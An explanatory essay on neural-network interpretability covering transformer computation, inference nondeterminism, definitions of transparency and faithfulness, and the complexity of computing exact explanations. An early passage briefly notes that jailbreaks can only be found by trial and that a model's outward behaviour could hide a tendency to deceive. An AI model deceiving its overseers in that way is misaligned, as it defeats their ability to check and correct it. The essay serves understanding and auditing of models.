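# Whether large neural networks can be made fully transparent, or only supplemented by external checks

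## How a large neural network produces an answer

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of a very large number of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. Its output depends on numbers called weights (or parameters), which set how strongly each step affects the next. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next; chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. A model can have billions or even trillions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that engineers start with random weights and give the model a great deal of text to predict, while a separate algorithm adjusts the weights after every attempt to make the correct next word slightly more likely. After trillions of attempts, the model predicts text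 well, but the procedure doesn't produce an explanation of why the weights work.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can explain afterwards how a network produced its answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a trained network's internal computation, draws people from companies and universities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ortega, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, bet strongly in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems this way by 2027. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, makes a similar case in *on optimism for interpretability*. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month after Amodei in *The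 Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argued that terabytes of weights may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of effort had produced almost nothing. They would rather study patterns across many neurons at once. A more radical response to the same doubt is to stop trying to explain the network's internals and rely on external checks, which are separate components that test, filter or limit the model's output.

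If developers cannot explain how a model works internally, they can only test its behaviour by trying prompts and examining the outputs. Amodei points out that they can then discover a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model past its safeguards) only by trial, and that a model's outward behaviour would hide a tendency to deceive. Where the law requires an explanation for a decision, as it does for mortgages, a lender cannot use a model that nobody can explain.

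### From text to a score for every token

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the arithmetic with an invented customer-support program whose text so far is the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please". The model scores every candidate for the fourth token.

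The software first looks up each token in a table of weights to get a list of numbers, called its embedding. Each token position then carries one such list through the network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. In outline, each layer in turn computes something from the current list and adds the result back to it. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. The numbers in the stream and those computed inside the layers are called activations. They are recomputed for each prompt, using the same weights.

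A layer has two halves. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At the position of "please", it computes a short list of numbers called a query. At each position up to and including that one, it computes a key and a value. It gets all of these by multiplying the stream by weights. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the query is (1, 0) and the three keys are (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0) and (0.2, 0), so their products with the query are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. The layer divides these by the square root of the lists' length, here √2, and converts them into shares that add up to one, about 31, 44 and 25 percent. It then averages the three values, (0.1, 0.8), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), in those proportions and gets (0.502, 0.436). Another set of weights converts this result to fit the stream. The position of "please" now also carries information from "order" and "refund". A real layer runs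 many such units, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own weights.

The second half of the layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately. It consists of neurons. If *x* is the stream at one position, a neuron computes

*a* = φ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *w* is the neuron's list of input weights, *b* a constant from training and φ a fixed curve that squashes most negative sums to roughly zero. The single number *a* is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies it by the neuron's list of output weights and adds the product to the stream. The curve is essential, since without it a stack of MLPs would collapse into one big multiplication. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so that halfway through a 50-layer model a hundred times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has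 places. They also report far less success in understanding MLPs than attention heads, and many neurons turn out to respond to several unrelated things.

After the last layer the software takes the stream at the final position and computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that the final list is (1.0, 0.5) and that the token "lookup_order" has output weights (2.0, 1.0). Its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. A formula called softmax converts the scores *z* into probabilities:

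*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. For a vocabulary of just four tokens Hydari and Iqbal get these values:

| Candidate | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

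Separate software, called the decoder, picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the text. The whole computation then starts again for the next token. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds.

### What "probabilistic" means, and where chance comes in

People often call language models probabilistic, a word that covers several different facts. One is that the network's output is a probability distribution. The network calculates this distribution from its weights and the input by arithmetic, without any randomness, so the same weights and input always give the 63.7 percent in the table. Chance is therefore not what makes this step hard to explain.

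The decoder can introduce a kind of chance. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so chance plays no part. Under sampling, it draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains that number. In the *T* = 1 column, any number below 0.637 gives "lookup_order", while 0.70 falls in the next interval and gives "escalate_case". In a support system, that one draw could determine whether a human gets involved. But the number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an ordinary algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal explain that if two copies of a model have the same weights, text, decoder and seed, and their arithmetic agrees, they compute the same distribution, draw the same number and append the same token at every step. Their demonstration code loads the small model GPT-2 twice on an ordinary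 processor and samples from both copies with the same seed; the two outputs should match token for token.

The condition about the arithmetic is hard to meet in practice. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. A change of order somewhere in a network shifts the scores very slightly. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two candidates are nearly tied, it can change which one scores highest, and all the text after that point may differ.

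*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measured how much a model's output varies when the same prompt is repeated. Researchers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

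The researchers attribute the differences to the way a server handles many users' requests together in a batch. The low-level routines on its chips split up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. When the researchers rewrote the routines to add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 with the new routines, and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second widely used serving program adopted the same approach.

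The effect can be much larger than a different birthplace in an answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups with different chip types, numbers of chips and batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups when the arithmetic used a common 16-bit format. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero on that test and close to zero elsewhere. In one example where the outputs diverged, the model gave "have" a 46.65 percent probability of being the next word and "know" 46.64 percent.

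Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab quotes and rejects this explanation because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave bit-identical results. That test seems to be strong evidence against the explanation, and Yuan and colleagues also varied batch size, which could account for the changing order instead. Under either explanation, the cause is the order of additions, which engineers can control with some trade-offs. They have to control all of it, however. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that outputs still diverge when the same model runs in different number formats, and its remedy reduces the divergence but doesn't eliminate it.

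A language model is a repeatable computation when its weights, input, seed and arithmetic are fixed, but repeatability doesn't make it easier to understand. Making the thousand Feynman answers identical did not help explain why the network puts "Queens" after "May 11, 1918, in".

### The run trace

Repeatability means that anyone who holds the weights can rerun an input and record every multiplication, addition and activation in order, producing a run trace. If the model works as an agent that queries databases or reads web pages, the operator must also have logged what came back, because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, fixing the random seed does not stop a web page from changing. The company that runs the model can produce a trace containing everything that affected the answer whenever it likes, but a customer who reaches the model only through the company's website cannot.

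The trouble is its length. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate the work for one token at

*C* ≈ 2*N* + 2 · *n*(layers) · *n*(context) · *d*

operations, where *N* is the number of weights without the embedding tables, *n*(context) the number of tokens in the text so far and *d* the length of the stream. The first term has a simple origin: each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) arrives at the same 2*N* as the limit for large models. The second term, for attention, is small as long as the text is short. In a model with 80 layers and a stream of 8,192 numbers, a plausible shape for 70 billion weights, it adds about 1 percent at 1,000 tokens and catches up with the first term only near 107,000.

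A dense model uses all its weights on every token, with about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token. A person reading one operation per second without stopping would need about 4,400 years for one token and 2.2 million years for a 500-token answer.

A computation can be very long and still be understandable. A web browser also executes billions of machine instructions in a few seconds, but programmers can understand it without reading them because people wrote its source code, which is far shorter than any record of its running and describes what each part is for. The code that runs a transformer is short too, but it is much the same for every transformer and explains almost nothing about a particular answer. Models differ mainly in their weights, which training produces without any description of what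 they do. Quanta Magazine compares the available data to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and concludes that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation", since they are of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

Collecting more traces would not help much with that. Each trace covers only the input that produced it, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of twenty tokens.

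## What it would mean for a network to be transparent

People who can record every step of a network's computation still call it a black box, even though such a record might seem to make it transparent in the ordinary sense of the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the meanings he inferred from their papers were inconsistent. He concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term first.

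### Transparent in what respect, and to whom

Lipton distinguishes three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and the weights to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Lipton notes that nobody can give a comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

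"Reasonable time" is vague, but Lipton thinks that human limits keep its plausible values within a few orders of magnitude. Large models take far too long by any of these values. A person would need 4,400 years to work through one token of a 70-billion-weight model, which is more than 200 million times longer than ten minutes.

Lipton also concludes that no type of model is transparent by nature. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, can be harder to simulate than a small neural network. Decomposability is fragile too. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has data on old age or weak immunity. Reading that weight as the effect of vaccination gives an intuitive explanation that may well be wrong.

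Later writers have used his terms differently. The 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* treats the three properties as levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, because anyone can add up three unlabeled columns of data by hand without knowing what the columns represent. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), "algorithmic transparency" means that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Every language model with published weights would seem to meet that definition, although deep networks don't meet Lipton's.

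Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency differently, into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. She argues that a person can have any of these without the others. For example, when cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of a balloon-borne telescope, a scientist who knows the algorithm and the code perfectly will still miss the error, because it exists only in that run. Programmers have also patched climate models so often, and with so little theoretical reason, that it can be hard to say which algorithm the whole program now carries out.

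Creel applies the same analysis to neural networks. At least for smaller ones, an observer can trace how thousands of neurons respond to an image and predict the classification. But the network still lacks what Creel calls functional transparency, because the observer doesn't know why it classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

None of this specifies who has to understand the network. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. The same process can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another, or opaque to someone today and not next year. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof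 in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to include. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "opacity" for both a property of AI systems and the situation of the humans who face them, two things that are easy to confuse.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never says which elements are relevant. If they are large steps, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all. Single additions are far too numerous to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The objection also applies to language models. An engineer can easily list the outputs of GPT-3's 96 layers, but it would be odd to call the model transparent to her for that reason. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that it is hard for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

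Transparency also depends on how much time the person using a system has to examine it. Creel rejects the idea that a computation is opaque because it runs too fast to follow, since anyone can read the logs afterwards. But Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, considers a process opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't survey its steps in a timely manner. A doctor with a patient waiting may face an opaque system even if a research team could explain its output by the end of the year.

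### Four standards

When people say that a network is or could become transparent, they usually have one of four standards in mind. The least demanding is a run trace, which covers a single input. A local explanation describes why the network gave one particular output, and a global explanation describes how it computes its outputs on all inputs. The most demanding is a guarantee over all inputs, which is a proof that the output always has some exactly stated property.

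A run trace doesn't supply a local explanation. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. But she may not know whether the earlier value is the reason for the later one, or what would have happened if one of the values had been different. A rejected borrower wants that last kind of knowledge, because she wants to know whether the bank would have approved her with less debt.

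Local explanations, which cover single predictions, don't explain the network as a whole. For image classifiers, a common kind is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would change the output most if altered. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Creel makes a related point about programs in general. Many have one path that anyone can follow, such as the path that immediately prints an error message, but a reader who understands it learns nothing about the rest of the program. She uses this point to criticize definitions like Lipton's simulatability, which can be read as requiring only that a person can work through a single prediction.

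Less obviously, a global explanation can fall short of a guarantee. Suppose a program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. A schoolchild can understand the whole program, yet mathematicians spent decades failing to prove that it stops for every starting number. In working software, the gap often has a more ordinary cause. Creel describes how cosmologists ran the same model through two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors that their field had not noticed, even though everyone knew what the packages were supposed to calculate.

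The standards are ordered by how much each demands, but meeting a higher one doesn't always mean meeting the lower ones. For example, softmax always gives probabilities that add up to one, apart from rounding. This is a guarantee over all inputs, and it holds for any set of weights, even random ones, but it doesn't explain why the model prefers one token to another.

### Faithful and complete explanations

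An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network in fact computes, and complete if it leaves out nothing that affects the output in question. A network small enough to write out shows how these can come apart. Its inputs *x* and *y* stand for a left and a right switch, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and its output is 1 when exactly one switch is on. It has two neurons:

*a*₁ = φ(*x* + *y*)

*a*₂ = φ(*x* + *y* − 1)

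output = *a*₁ − 2*a*₂

Here φ replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. So *a*₁ is the number of switches that are on, and *a*₂ is active only when both are on, and then it cancels that count.

Suppose someone explains the network by saying that turning on either switch raises *a*₁, which raises the output. This explanation is faithful, since the network does work that way, but incomplete. A person who relied on it would expect an output of 2 with both switches on, but the network gives 0.

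Now suppose someone else says that *a*₁ detects "left on, right off", that *a*₂ detects "right on, left off", and that the output is their sum. This account has a place for both switches and both neurons, and it gives the right output every time. It leaves nothing out, but it is false:

| Left, right | Network: *a*₁, *a*₂ | Network: output | False account: *a*₁, *a*₂ | False account: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
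| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Looking only at outputs can't reveal the error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs *D*, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations on inputs from *D*. The false account of the switches is behaviourally faithful on all four inputs but fails the explanatory test in the last two rows. If *D* contained only the first two rows, the account would pass both tests. An explanation tested on one kind of text may therefore be wrong about another.

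Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model put the first model's strategy into words. Researchers trained the second model on human players' explanations, so it learned to produce the explanations a person would give, which might not describe how the first model chose its actions.

LIME is a program that explains another model's prediction by fitting a simple linear model to that model's behaviour around one case. It then lists a few factors, such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" for a diagnosis of flu. Creel finds this list useful, and accurate about which factors mattered near that case. But the list doesn't faithfully describe the diagnostic system's procedure, which weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and never builds a short list of symptoms.

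A true but partial explanation can still be valuable. Creel recounts how Google researchers generated images that would raise an image classifier's score for "dumbbell". The images showed dumbbells with forearms attached, so the researchers learned that the network was using arms as evidence, but not which neurons to change. Researchers usually respond to such a problem by retraining the network, perhaps with pictures of dumbbells that nobody is holding.

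### What mechanistic interpretability sets out to deliver

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network only up to its probability distribution. For the customer-support program, it would account for the 63.7 percent probability that the model gave to "lookup_order", but not for the random draw that picked a token or for anything the software did next. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions that help people predict its behavior. A causal-mechanistic explanation runs step by step from input to output without unexplained gaps, which comes close to requiring completeness. It is not enough to report a correlation or to say what a component is for. An explanation is falsifiable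 if some experiment could show it to be wrong.

This definition excludes much useful work, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, which counts as a system-level explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not dismiss such work, and they concede that people deal with whole systems, whose behaviour a model-level account may not explain.

Explanatory faithfulness has a more serious problem as a goal. An exact copy of the network matches its activations at every layer, so it scores as well as any explanation could, but it is no easier to understand than the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem by also requiring an explanation to compress what it describes in a way that helps people understand it. Compression alone isn't enough, they note, because a zip file is compressed but no more intelligible. They accept that the best explanation therefore depends on which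 concepts the interpreter already has and what she wants to do with the explanation. Someone who wants to steer a model crudely needs less precision than someone who has to vouch for its safety. They also assume, without argument, that people can understand most of what matters in these networks.

### Four hard cases

The standards are easier to judge on things more familiar than a language model, so the table applies them to four awkward cases, assuming a reader with ordinary tools.

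| Case | Run trace | Local explanation | Global explanation | Guarantee over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with a million leaves | Yes | Yes | Exists, but too long to follow | Yes, for simple properties |
| Compiled program without source code | Yes | With effort | For its author | Only if someone proves it |
| Computer-checked proof too long to read | Yes | One case at a time | In outline | Yes |
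| Expert who can't say how she decides | No | Only a story nobody can check | No | No |

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and each leaf at the end of a branch holds an answer. An evenly branched tree with about a million leaves is only 20 questions deep. At one question per second, a doctor can read the reasons for one patient's result in 20 seconds, and those reasons are faithful and complete. Reading every question in the tree would take her 12 days without sleep, and she would still hardly grasp the whole. Lipton had this difference in mind when he suggested that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* capped the depth of its trees, which kept them simulatable by limiting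 both size and work. A tree five questions deep has at most 32 leaves. A computer can check all the leaves of the million-leaf tree and confirm, for example, that none sends home a patient with dangerously high blood pressure. The large tree therefore meets the most demanding standard for that property but fails the standard below it for a human reader.

How transparent a compiled program is depends on who is examining it. A company that sells software usually keeps the source code and ships only machine instructions. The buyer can run these one at a time and record the result, and a patient specialist may work out what some of them do. The program's author already knows how it works, but even her knowledge has gaps, because programming languages are designed to hide the machine code. Creel gives the example of Python's ready-made integration functions, which may accept a programmer's data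 and return a number without performing the calculation she expected. A trained network, by contrast, has no author who ever knew how it worked.

The best-known proof too long to read is that of the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken, who proved it in 1976, acknowledge that nobody can check the proof without a computer. It involves more than a thousand configurations. According to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, some mathematicians complained from the start that it lacked structure. If the proof is correct, it guarantees the result for every possible map, but many readers still don't see why four colours are enough.

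The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called such proofs unsurveyable, since mathematicians can't check them by hand. Beisbart reports Paul Teller's reply that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations, with a computer's help. Tymoczko and Teller disagree about how much of the work a tool may do before the person is no longer following the argument herself. She still has to read every step if the tool only finds and displays them, but if it also checks them, she learns that the result holds and may learn little about why.

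Human experts are the least transparent of all. A radiologist may spot tumours reliably without being able to say how. Nobody can record what every cell in her brain did while she looked at the scan, whereas researchers can observe every activation in a neural network exactly, repeat the same run and change any value to see what follows. Lipton observes that humans have none of his three forms of transparency, and that people may decide by one process and explain by another. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) likewise describes human minds as often opaque to each other and sometimes to themselves. If the radiologist does offer reasons, they may be sincere and still wrong. Lipton cites university admissions, where officers have credited decisions to virtues like "leadership" that in fact disguised racial or gender discrimination. Patients still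 accept the radiologist's judgement, presumably because of her record, which gives them a reason to trust her but doesn't explain how she reaches her conclusions.

### The same network, transparent and opaque

Amodei's hopes and Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts concern something more ambitious than most of the above. In the sense that matters to their dispute, a network is fully transparent if it has a faithful and complete global explanation that a person can follow with the help of tools. Whether a given network meets this condition still depends on the person and the tools.

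Suppose that researchers finish such an explanation for a bank's 70-billion-weight model, and that it fills 40,000 searchable pages. The team that wrote it can follow any part and see how the parts connect, so the model is fully transparent to them. A loan officer with ten minutes per applicant can't use it, so by Schliesser's definition the model remains opaque to her. A faithful local explanation half a page long would help her more. A regulator might want proof that the model will never reveal one customer's account number to another. The 40,000 pages would probably help in looking for a proof, but they don't contain one, and if the regulator requires a guarantee over all inputs, she will say that the model isn't transparent enough. A developer who used "transparent" to refer only to the run trace could have called the model fully transparent before the team started writing the explanation.

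## How hard it is to compute an exact explanation

The 40,000-page explanation of the bank's model is imaginary, and a common argument holds that nobody could ever write it:

1. A network's decision follows a path through its weights.
2. To explain the decision, someone has to find which parts of the path mattered.
3. Finding those parts exactly takes more computation than anyone will ever have.
4. So exact explanations of large networks are out of reach.

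Theorems from computer science support the claim that exact explanations are hard to compute, but they mostly concern the smallest possible explanation and the hardest possible network.

### One path through a small network

A path has a clear meaning when the neurons use the curve φ from the switch example, which engineers call ReLU. A neuron is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. A neuron that is off passes nothing on, so its output weights make no difference to that answer. Here is a network with three neurons and two inputs, which can now be any numbers:

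*a*₁ = φ(*x*)

*a*₂ = φ(*y*)

*a*₃ = φ(*x* + *y* − 1)

output = *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 2*a*₃

With *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.6, the three sums are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so all the neurons are on and the output is 0.6. With *x* = 0.3 and *y* = 0.4, the last sum is −0.3, so *a*₃ is off and the output is 0.7. The network computes these sums anyway, so finding the on/off pattern for one input takes almost no extra computation.

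Each neuron switches at a straight line: *x* = 0, *y* = 0 or *x* + *y* = 1. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, and these three do produce seven. All inputs in a region share one pattern, and within a region the network is a simple formula:

| Neurons on | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | *x* ≤ 0, *y* ≤ 0 | 0 |
| *a*₁ | *x* > 0, *y* ≤ 0, *x* + *y* ≤ 1 | *x* |
| *a*₂ | *x* ≤ 0, *y* > 0, *x* + *y* ≤ 1 | *y* |
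| *a*₁, *a*₂ | *x* > 0, *y* > 0, *x* + *y* ≤ 1 | *x* + *y* |
| *a*₁, *a*₃ | *x* > 0, *y* ≤ 0, *x* + *y* > 1 | 2 − *x* − 2*y* |
| *a*₂, *a*₃ | *x* ≤ 0, *y* > 0, *x* + *y* > 1 | 2 − 2*x* − *y* |
| all | *x* > 0, *y* > 0, *x* + *y* > 1 | 2 − *x* − *y* |

The eighth combination, with only *a*₃ on, never occurs, because two numbers that are both zero or less can't add up to more than 1. The seven rows explain the network faithfully and completely, and anyone can follow them.

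The premise about a path holds for networks of this kind. It fits transformers less well, because attention heads split their weight across positions, and almost every position contributes something.

The number of possible patterns grows quickly with size. A layer of 100 neurons can divide the plane into 5,051 regions. With ten inputs instead of two, it can produce about 19 trillion, and each further layer can divide every region again. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard set of test networks called ACAS Xu, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, which allows at most about 10³⁸ regions. A trained network may have far fewer, but a claim about all inputs, such as that the output never exceeds 1, must hold in every region,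 and no computer could check 10³⁸ regions one at a time.

### Which parts of the input mattered

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives "what mattered" an exact meaning. In its example, a journal uses a program to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might ask what minimum change would have got the paper accepted, what share of papers with certain features the program accepts, or which features were enough by themselves for the rejection. An answer to the last question could be that the paper had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, so nothing else about it could have changed the decision.

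That last answer is a sufficient reason. It is a set *S* of input features, with the values they have in this case, that fixes the output whatever the other features are. In symbols, *S* is a sufficient reason for the output of model *M* on input *x* if

*M*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*) for every input *x*′ that agrees with *x* on *S*.

A model that reads three bits and outputs the majority value gives 1 for the input 1, 1, 0. The first two bits are a sufficient reason for this output, because it stays 1 whether the third bit is 0 or 1. The first bit alone is not sufficient, nor are the first and third together, because the input 1, 0, 0 gives 0. For the input 1, 1, 1, any two bits are sufficient, so there are three equally small reasons and no single correct one. The whole input is always a sufficient reason too, but it is useless as an explanation.

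Checking a proposed reason by brute force means trying every combination of the features it leaves open. Sixty yes-or-no features have more than 10¹⁸ combinations. But a problem with many cases can still be easy. In a majority vote of 101 bits, 51 ones settle the result, so there is no need to try all 2⁵⁰ ways to fill in the rest. The theorems concern whether a comparable shortcut exists for neural networks in general.

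### How computer scientists grade difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size, *n*. The class P contains the problems that some program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check quickly. "Could this applicant get the loan by changing at most five features?" is in NP because anyone can confirm a "yes" by running the model on the changed application. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such evidence. "Are these features a sufficient reason for the decision?" is in coNP because one application with the same values for those features but a different decision proves a "no". A "yes" means that the decision stays the same whatever values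 the other features take.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, combines an NP search with a coNP check. An example is "Is there a sufficient reason with at most five features?" The search is for a set of features, and checking whether a proposed set is sufficient is itself a coNP problem. Σ₂ᵖ problems would be in NP if computers could answer any NP question instantly.

A problem is complete for a class if it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Most experts believe that no program can solve all cases of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. Nobody has proved either belief, and the hardness results depend on them. Counting problems have their own class, #P, whose complete problems are also thought to be infeasible.

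### Hard questions about simple models

Barceló and colleagues used these classes to compare decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks of ReLU neurons, all with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. Decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin. A perceptron is a network without hidden layers that adds up weighted features and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold.

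| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most *k* features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

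For a perceptron, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy. A program ranks the features by how strongly each one pushed towards the actual output, takes the top *k*, and tests whether the output stays the same when all the other features push against it.

Multilayer networks are hard to explain exactly because ReLU neurons can imitate logic gates. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, and φ is the ReLU function, then φ(1 − *x*) computes "not *x*" and φ(*x* + *y* − 1) computes "*x* and *y*". A program can therefore quickly convert any logic circuit into an equivalent network. A fast method for answering these questions about every network would also answer the corresponding questions about every logic circuit, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

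The entry for decision diagrams in the third row is more surprising, because the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. The answers along the branch that leads to a patient's result are a sufficient reason for it, but some of them may have been unnecessary, and finding the shortest sufficient set can be computationally infeasible. This weakens the argument for giving up on networks. If a model were unexplainable whenever its shortest explanation was hard to compute, decision trees would be unexplainable too, yet most people regard them as the standard example of an explainable model.

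The question in the last row is hard to answer exactly even for perceptrons, but a program can estimate the count as closely as desired in reasonable time. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no such method exists for multilayer networks.

All the results for networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers, so the ordinary complexity classes can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. With a finer classification, and under another unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues show that the question in the first row is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6, if the weights have few digits. They don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability, and they describe their focus on worst cases as a limitation.

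### Finding the parts inside the network

Sufficient reasons consist of input features, but the argument about paths concerns the network's interior. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the corresponding questions for circuits, which it defines as subsets of a network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are switched off. The paper studies a local version of each question, for known inputs, and a global version, for all possible inputs.

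| Task | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small circuit that gives the output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
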